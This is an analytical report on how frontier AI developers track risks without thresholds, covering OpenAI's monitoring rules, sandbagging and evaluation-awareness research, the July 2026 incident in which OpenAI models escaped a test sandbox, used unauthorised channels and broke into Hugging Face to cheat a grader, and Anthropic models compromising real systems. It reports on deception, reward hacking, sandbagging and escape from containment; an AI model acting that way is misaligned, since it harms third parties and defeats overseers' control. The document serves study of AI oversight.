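OpenAI has nevertheless introduced controls against some of the behaviour the Research Categories describe. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model processes. It passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The last of these is the subject of one Research Category. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity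 if the system raises its highest-priority alert and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI introduced the requirement after a model broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

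The monitoring rule shows that a developer can require a safeguard without measuring the specific capability it is worried about. OpenAI only needs to decide whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, not how deceptive it is. In April 2025, the company could have written a similar rule for undermining safeguards. It introduced the monitoring rule outside its framework, so the category's formal status is unchanged, even though OpenAI now does much more about the risk.

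### Outcomes and durations

The table below counts months up to December 5, 2026, rounded to the nearest month. It covers only each company's main framework, so tiers in the compliance documents do not count as thresholds.

| Domain | Changes of status | Months with a threshold | Months monitored | Months since leaving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy, Dec 2023; own Tracked Category, Apr 2025 | 36 | 0 | – | Kept its threshold |
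| OpenAI: long-range autonomy | Part of model autonomy, Dec 2023; Research Category, Apr 2025 | 16 | 20 | – | Demoted |
| OpenAI: autonomous replication | Part of model autonomy, Dec 2023; Research Category, Apr 2025 | 16 | 20 | – | Demoted |
| OpenAI: nuclear and radiological | Part of CBRN, Dec 2023; Research Category, Apr 2025 | 16 | 20 | – | Demoted |
| OpenAI: persuasion | Own category, Dec 2023; dropped, Apr 2025 | 16 | 0 | 20 | Removed |
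| OpenAI: sandbagging | Research Category, Apr 2025 | 0 | 20 | – | Unchanged |
| OpenAI: undermining safeguards | Research Category, Apr 2025 | 0 | 20 | – | Unchanged |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Exploratory, Feb 2025; TCL, Apr 2026 | 8 | 14 | – | Promoted |
| Google: harmful manipulation | Exploratory CCL, Sep 2025 | 14 | 0 | – | Added with a threshold |
| Anthropic: cyber operations | Under investigation, Oct 2024; dropped, Feb 2026 | 0 | 16 | 9 | Removed |
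| Anthropic: autonomous replication | Trigger, Sep 2023; checkpoint, Oct 2024; replaced, Feb 2026 | 13 | 16 | 9 | Demoted, then removed |
| Anthropic: nuclear and radiological | Under CBRN thresholds by Oct 2024; dropped, Feb 2026 | At least 16 | 0 | 9 | Removed |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | Reporting duty, Feb 2026 | 0 | 9 | – | Unchanged |

### Who decided

The companies made all of these decisions themselves. OpenAI has described its procedure in the most detail. Under the beta framework, which was in force when OpenAI demoted nuclear risk and removed persuasion, any team that wanted a change had to submit the proposed text with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The proposal then followed the same route as a release decision. If OpenAI followed this procedure, it has an internal document that summarizes the evidence against removing persuasion, but it has published only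 its reasons for the change.

Version 2 keeps the same decision-making chain but does not repeat the requirement to summarise the opposing evidence. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has stricter rules on publication, requiring OpenAI to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's legal department oversees all changes to the framework, and material changes also go to a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight.

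It is less certain who at OpenAI would now propose giving a Research Category a threshold. In 2023, OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to look for unknown risks, make the case for new categories, and report monthly to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The dispute matters because somebody has to develop threat models and tests for a Research Category before OpenAI will consider a threshold.

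Google and Anthropic have said less about who chose to add or drop domains. Google's 2025 framework named several internal councils that could approve the response to a model near a threshold, one of which also reviewed the framework's implementation. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers concern the quality of the reports and don't extend to deciding which risks have thresholds.

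### What so few cases can show

The 13 histories reflect fewer than 13 independent decisions. OpenAI set the current status of all seven of its domains in one document, and Anthropic made its three removals in a single rewrite. The percentage of monitored categories that gain thresholds would therefore mean very little. If OpenAI promoted two of the Research Categories in its next framework, the total number of promotions would rise from one to three.

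The number of months a domain has been monitored is also a poor measure of how many chances it has had to gain a threshold. Google revised its framework twice before it had promoted stealth. Anthropic did not promote cyber operations in two revisions and dropped it in the third. OpenAI appears to have published no revision since it created the Research Categories, so the 20 months without a promotion may reflect how rarely it updates the framework more than its view of those risks.

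The cases show that a monitored category can gain a threshold and that a long investigation can end without one. Across the three companies, four domains became monitored categories by losing a threshold, while only one monitored category gained one. OpenAI says it may eventually mature Research Categories into Tracked Categories, but three of its five Research Categories previously had thresholds. This suggests that monitored categories are not mainly for new risks that have yet to receive thresholds.

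In their public explanations, the companies say little about whether monitoring caused any of these changes. OpenAI attributed its demotions to its new criteria and immature threat models, and Google said it wanted to catch less extreme risks sooner. Neither company cited a test result in its announcement showing that its models had become more or less dangerous in the relevant domain.

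## The case that monitoring gives early warning

Monitoring could still be worthwhile if it lets developers see a danger coming. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. A developer that lists a risk does research on it.
2. The research detects growth in the capability before it reaches a dangerous level.
3. Someone with the authority to act sees the result.
4. Enough time remains to act.

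The argument fails if any of these is false. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of holding in a given case, independently of the others, the developer would get a usable warning only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

### Whether listing a risk leads to research

Researchers often study a risk before any framework lists it, so it is hard to know how much credit the listing deserves. OpenAI made sandbagging a Research Category in April 2025. Four months earlier, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) had reported sandbagging in several models, which deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that high scores would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. Companies also test for risks they don't list, as Anthropic did with cyber capability after dropping cyberattack from its policy. And a company can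 list a risk but do very little about it. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets no minimum amount of work for a Research Category.

A defender of monitoring can reply that listing a category makes research on it more likely, though not certain. An employee who wants computing power for a sandbagging test can point to the framework, and a journalist can ask what the company has done on the category. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 presented its sandbagging results as an update on that Research Category, so in at least one case the listing shaped what the company reported. It may also have shaped what the company tested, though it might well have run the same tests anyway.

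### Whether tests detect growth early enough

The clearest example of a developer watching a capability grow is in cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI warned that some upcoming models might reach the High level.

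However, OpenAI had to measure cybersecurity because it was a Tracked Category, and it has no such duty for self-replication. The increase also took only three months. A company that tested twice a year could have seen its models go from failing most of the challenges to solving most of them, with no result in between.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter most to automating AI research are also becoming harder to test. Sandbagging makes the problem worse, because a model that hides a growing ability will produce flat scores.

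The best reply is that an early warning does not have to be precise. A test might show only that a model has between an eighth and a half of the dangerous capability. That result is too imprecise to settle whether to release the model, but it is enough reason to start building safeguards.

### Whether anyone with authority sees the result

A finding may stay with the team that made it, or reach leaders who have commercial reasons to play it down. Outside assessors can help with both problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from within the company. The arrangement includes protocols for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results.

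METR had already done something similar at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff but could redact anything not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material.

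The report's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

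Outside assessors can therefore spot a danger that the public can't see. But METR could not show readers most of its evidence, and only Anthropic could decide what to do about the finding. The risk also had a stated threshold, so Cotra could compare the finding with it. An assessor who found the same kind of growth in self-replication at OpenAI could say that it looked worrying, but not that it had passed a level the company considered dangerous.

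### How much warning is enough

A warning is useful only if the time between the first sign and the danger is longer than the time the developer needs to respond. The developer has to wait for a review, reach a decision and build safeguards. If the capability doubles at a steady rate, the condition is:

*doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ level at first sign) > waiting time + decision time + building time*

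The left side is the time remaining. The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the first sign and the danger.

One can use the doubling time of AI models' "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. If the first sign comes when a model has a quarter of the dangerous capability, two doublings remain, and the developer has about 7.2 months.

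Suppose the developer reviews the risk once a year, and the sign appears halfway between reviews. The developer waits six months for the next review, takes one month to decide and needs four to build safeguards. The total is 11 months, so the safeguards arrive 3.8 months too late. If the developer instead tests at each release and waits only one month for a review, the total is six months and it has 1.2 months to spare.

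Only the doubling time in this example is a measurement. The other numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how much depends on them.

| Scenario | Months remaining at first sign | Wait + decision + building, in months | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review, sign at a quarter of the dangerous level | 7.2 | 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 | −3.8 |
| Test at each release, sign at a quarter | 7.2 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | +1.2 |
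| Annual review, sign at an eighth | 10.8 | 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 | −0.2 |
| Annual review, sign at a quarter, safeguards already built | 7.2 | 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 | +0.2 |
| Test at each release, sign at a quarter, doubling every 89 days | 5.8 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | −0.2 |

In this example, a test twice as sensitive gains the developer 3.6 months, while testing at each release gains five. More frequent reviews are probably also easier to arrange, since they don't require scientific progress. Building safeguards in advance helps too, but a developer is unlikely to do so for a risk whose threat model it considers immature.

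The estimate of four months for building may be too pessimistic. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. It had a head start, because it had already moved staff onto security work after the Hugging Face incident in July. But even if building took only one month, a developer with an annual review would need eight months in total and would still be late.

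A developer can also pause the dangerous work until its safeguards are ready, as OpenAI partly did that August. The time needed to build them then matters much less. But a pause does little to make up for a long wait before the review, because the developer still has to notice the sign and decide to pause.

### How far to trust the calculation

The last row of the table uses a doubling time from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's previous set of tasks gave 109 days, or about 3.6 months. Whether a developer that tests at each release responds in time depends on which set of tasks is used.

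An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found the trend fairly solid after accounting for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would shift the 7.2-month doubling time by about three weeks and would not alter either of the first two results in the table.

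The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the dangerous level is a fixed task length, a model that seemed to be at a quarter of that level could really be more than halfway there, leaving only 2.9 months. A developer that relies on early warning should therefore worry at least as much about its models' current level as about how fast they are improving.

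The calculation also assumes that progress is steady, but METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. A developer that based its doubling time on 2025 models could easily overestimate how long it has.

Task length is also only a stand-in for danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizons. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at escaping human control, and it may be no better at helping someone build a radiological weapon. OpenAI has not said what length of task would make a model's long-range autonomy dangerous, so nobody can apply the formula to its actual models.

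Some critics think the trend exaggerates what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. If Naam is right, developers have more time to deal with dangers that require long, messy projects in the real world. His argument is less reassuring about computer intrusion, which is more like METR's tasks.

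### What evaluators found about sandbagging

Sandbagging is a good test of the argument because it is a monitored category that researchers have studied a lot. Much of this work concerns the related ability of models to recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in the results than it is.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

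In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research studied how recognising a test affects covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test. They trained models to reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not identify a situation as a test.

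The same problem affects the results OpenAI published for GPT-5. Apollo found deceptive actions in about 4% of its runs, down from 8% for o3. It is hard to know how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

Sandbagging is difficult to detect, even for people looking for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the underperforming models. Studying the models' answers failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training recovered the hidden abilities, sometimes after a single correct example, but it also improved some honest models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

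These studies support the first half of the argument for early warning. Researchers studied the risk and found the behaviour while it was still mostly confined to experiments. OpenAI took part in some of the work, so its staff knew about the results. The work produced a promising training method and a practical way to recover hidden abilities, but no threshold.

The results are also hard to interpret because nobody has said how much sandbagging would be dangerous. Without that level, a developer can't calculate lead time or tell whether a fall from 8% to 4% leaves it far from danger or close to it. The developer could set a level by stating how large an error in its biology or cyber tests it would tolerate.

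Incidents in 2026 showed that awareness of being tested can also make models more reckless. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that year. According to Anthropic, their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this has less reason to hold back. OpenAI's models similarly kept attacking real systems, partly because of their beliefs about how the test would be graded.

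### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were mostly trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test. They shared what they learned through channels they were not authorised to use. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another.

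Many of the models already had the right answer. They had read about the public version of the test and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so some continued their attack for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets.

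OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

- In late May, an internal team saw a model exchanging messages without permission and some models reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call looked into it and decided that the test could continue.
- On July 5, after the models' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, but the leaders responsible did not know how significant the earlier messages were.
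- On July 19, another alert led to the investigation that uncovered the attack. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion three days earlier.

OpenAI did not know about the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Yet about six weeks passed between the first observation and the break-in around July 11. That was plenty of time for OpenAI to stop the tests or watch them with monitors it already had. The third premise of the argument for early warning failed in this case, because the people who saw the first signs and the people who could have acted on them did not have the same information.

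OpenAI could also have measured a trend that it identified only in retrospect. When it reviewed the training of the research model, it found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on. Monitoring is supposed to detect this kind of gradual growth.

OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, covered many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident occurred. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The response to a serious alert would therefore take about an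 hour, well within the warning time. OpenAI's estimate of the warning time may be somewhat optimistic, because it was made after the incident, using monitors that OpenAI had improved with what it learned from the incident.

### Whether the Research Categories helped

The models' behaviour fits two of OpenAI's Research Categories, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy. OpenAI does not mention the Research Categories in its public accounts of the incident, so it is unclear whether they had already led to tests or safeguards that applied to the research model. OpenAI did have relevant safeguards, including the monitors, but there is no public evidence that the monitors came from work on these categories, and they were not switched on for these tests.

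OpenAI had recognised the general danger in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28. The framework applies in some cases to models used only inside the company, where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". By coincidence, the internal team first saw models doing roughly that around the same time.

A threshold might not have prevented the incident either. OpenAI has to sufficiently reduce a risk during development only if the capability is Critical, and the research model was never meant for release. A threshold for undermining safeguards would have helped only if it applied during development and OpenAI had checked the model against it before running the cyber tests.

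The incident was a much more effective warning than the categories, although early warning is meant to come before an accident. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and has since required monitoring for this kind of test, written clearer rules on who can stop a run, and begun training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an analysis, but Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Information about the missed signs in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

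Anthropic had a similar problem and found out about it even later. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The incidents involved six runs, and the earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026).

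Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Anthropic had held the records of the April incident for about three months without noticing it. After OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look, it published its first findings within nine days.

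## The case that monitoring defers commitment

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their rules after models had broken into real systems, and not when their own staff or records first showed a problem. A sceptic can explain this without accusing anyone of carelessness. A company that monitors a risk without setting a threshold keeps its options open, and it has reasons to keep them open for as long as it can. The argument has four premises:

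1. A company is more likely to respect a threshold if it wrote the threshold before it knew what respecting it would cost.
2. A monitored category postpones the choice until a model with the capability exists, which is when holding the model back costs most.
3. The developer alone judges when the evidence is strong enough to act.
4. Listing a risk earns the developer credit with the public and regulators, so it loses little by leaving out the threshold.

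If all four are true, a developer could leave a risk in a monitored category for years while believing it was about to decide.

### When an early promise changes a decision

Suppose that holding back a finished model would cost a company $500 million, and that the company values the added safety at $300 million. It will release the model. Now suppose it had publicly promised to hold back any such model, and that breaking the promise would cost it $250 million in lost trust. Holding back is now worth $550 million, so the company keeps its promise. The figures are invented, but the condition is general. A promise changes the decision only if

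*V < C < V + R*

where *V* is the value the company puts on the added safety, *C* is the cost of holding back and *R* is the cost of breaking the promise. If *C* is below *V*, the company would have held back anyway. If *C* is above *V + R*, it will break the promise or rewrite it.

*R* is close to zero for a monitored category because the company has promised nothing about what it will do with the model. *R* is also low for a vague promise, since the company can reinterpret it without admitting a breach. *V* is an estimate by people who may have spent a year building the model, so it will probably fall as the release date approaches.

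Critics have made parts of this argument about Anthropic, though they object to voluntary restraint in general more than to the lack of thresholds for some risks. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei (2026) had accepted part of the premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay Karpf was answering, where he wrote that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute.

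### Credit for listing a risk

The best evidence that companies earn credit for listing a risk comes from April 2025, when OpenAI introduced its Research Categories. Fortune reported that several experts praised the new framework, partly for its stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication and the evasion of safeguards. Yet OpenAI had just removed the threshold for autonomous replication. Some readers evidently mistook the category's greater prominence for a stronger commitment. Other experts objected to the new framework.

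Published comparisons of frameworks are inconsistent in how they treat risk categories that a company lists without setting a threshold. METR's comparison left out OpenAI's Research Categories but included Anthropic's cyber operations category, which the Frontier Model Forum's comparison listed as a threshold. Neither comparison grades the companies, so neither is evidence that a rating would reward a company just for listing a category. But a grader who relied on the Forum's comparison would give Anthropic credit for a threshold that Anthropic had expressly declined to set.

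This means that a company that replaces a threshold with a promise of research may be penalized less for the change than one might expect. It does not prove that a company lists risks in order to earn credit.

### How OpenAI applied its Critical level to Astra

Astra is the best test of whether a company will keep to an early threshold when it affects a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical cyber level until it had specified safeguards, but it left them unspecified for almost 16 months.

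On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually, so the threshold affected when and how the model would be released, but probably not whether it would be.

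The threshold also explains only part of the slowdown. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had stopped running models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the same incident, although OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra as reasons for its slower pace. Two narrower measures clearly came from the threshold. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, while its general rule covered only training and evaluations. It also applied its strictest security standard to all work on Astra. On August 18, a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to environments that met the standard, with priority given to safety and alignment research.

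OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and the evidence was strong. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra discovered two other flaws and used them in an attack. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that let it run commands on the computer itself after a browser opened a web page.

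This is good evidence for the first premise. OpenAI applied the definition it had written in 2025 and did not make it harder to meet when its own flagship model met it. It also did not use its clause on less careful rivals to relax its safeguards. OpenAI had commercial reasons to look for a way to avoid its commitments. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative, and Astra went on sale at the same price as Anthropic's Fable 5.

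But OpenAI had fixed only half of the rule in advance. It didn't decide what safeguards would be good enough until August, with a finished model waiting. On its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and there are further layers of protection if the model fails to refuse. OpenAI's framework calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the September announcement gives Astra's score without the threshold. An outsider can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI set a threshold beforehand that Astra met, or accepted 91.5% because that was what Astra achieved.

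The alignment evidence raises a similar question. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether the models would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revision explains how this test related to Astra's training and adds a caveat that readers needed on the day of release, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

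Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect when OpenAI confirmed the level, the company had nothing to halt, because it described the safeguards on the same day. That reading makes the promise almost worthless, since a developer could always postpone the confirmation until its safeguards were ready. If the promise took effect on August 7, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra development until it had a written standard, and it did not. The framework partly supports the second reading, because OpenAI wrote that even models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level need extra safeguards during development.

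The release was gradual, but only briefly. Semafor reported that access would at first be limited to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes launch text that promised the model to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", which would leave businesses little time to repair their software. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities more substantially, giving them first to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitors might also slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, by mistaking it for misuse.

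### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's experience in February 2026 supports the first premise less strongly. Its policy at the time required an "affirmative case" about misalignment risks once a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

On February 10, despite growing doubts, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and it published the sabotage risk report it had separately promised. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy, including the threshold.

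On a charitable view, Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required without waiting to be sure that a model had reached it. A report on sabotage covers largely the same issues as an affirmative case about misaligned goals. The company also voluntarily disclosed its doubts. It is unlikely to have written a comprehensive new policy in two weeks, so the timing doesn't show that it changed the rule to avoid the threshold.

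The episode still shows how a company can avoid being held to a threshold. Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on the company, so as the evidence became more subjective, Anthropic should have moved towards declaring the threshold crossed. Instead, it judged in its own favour, supplied a substitute for the required response, and then wrote a new threshold with a different response. In terms of the condition above, Anthropic never had to bear *R*, because it changed its promise before conceding that the promise applied.

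The outcome for safety may have been about the same, since the public got a report either way. But if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, readers in 2026 would have known that a leading developer's model could do a junior researcher's job, and they could have compared the report with the written requirements for an affirmative case.

### Restricting Mythos without a threshold

Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected organisations and gave the public the more guarded Fable 5, although it had never set a cyber threshold. Developers therefore sometimes act without a threshold forcing them to.

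Anthropic had already described plans to vary access in October 2024. Under a tiered system, it would vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work before adjusting the safeguards for them. It called these plans non-binding, and they mainly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The division between Mythos and Fable applies much the same idea to hacking. Anthropic's voluntary policy did not require this division, though the cyber tiers in the company's compliance framework for California may have contributed to it.

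Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra pose the same risk, but only OpenAI had a threshold for it. OpenAI gave selected organisations access to Astra days before paying customers, whereas Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos 5 at all. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because ordinary users of both companies' products get a model with restricted cyber capabilities. Still, Anthropic was at least as cautious as OpenAI despite having no threshold. The second premise, that a developer will find it hardest to act once the model exists, is therefore at most a tendency.

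Anthropic may have had little choice but to restrain the release. Semafor noted that Mythos's capabilities had prompted scrutiny from regulators, and that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on the model the day Astra came out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. If he is right, one restrained release is weak evidence of how Anthropic will handle the next.

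### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of the announcement. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

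The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A newly listed company has strong reasons not to tell shareholders that its next product will be late. But the delay did not affect any model already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so most of the cost lay in the future. Rojas also reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. That is a more convincing sign of commitment than a changed date, because it uses staff time that the company badly needs.

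METR estimates that the length of task AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, so the six-week delay is roughly 0.38 of a doubling. If every later Anthropic model also arrives six weeks late and nothing else changes, the company's best model at any given date will handle tasks about 23% shorter than it otherwise would have (1 − 2^−0.38). This difference is noticeable but small compared with a year's change.

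Anthropic's policy contained a promise to delay, but its conditions probably weren't met. One part requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, whereas Amodei, explaining why six weeks was a lot, wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The other part applies only if Anthropic's safety measures are worse than its competitors', and Amodei did not suggest they were. In April, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it could still pause development even when the policy did not require it.

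In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

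Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Having seen the number, he thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself. The waits would then total 84 days, which Anthropic could spend on other work. Häggström is right that this would not contain a runaway process, although Amodei called it an experiment and a "first small step".

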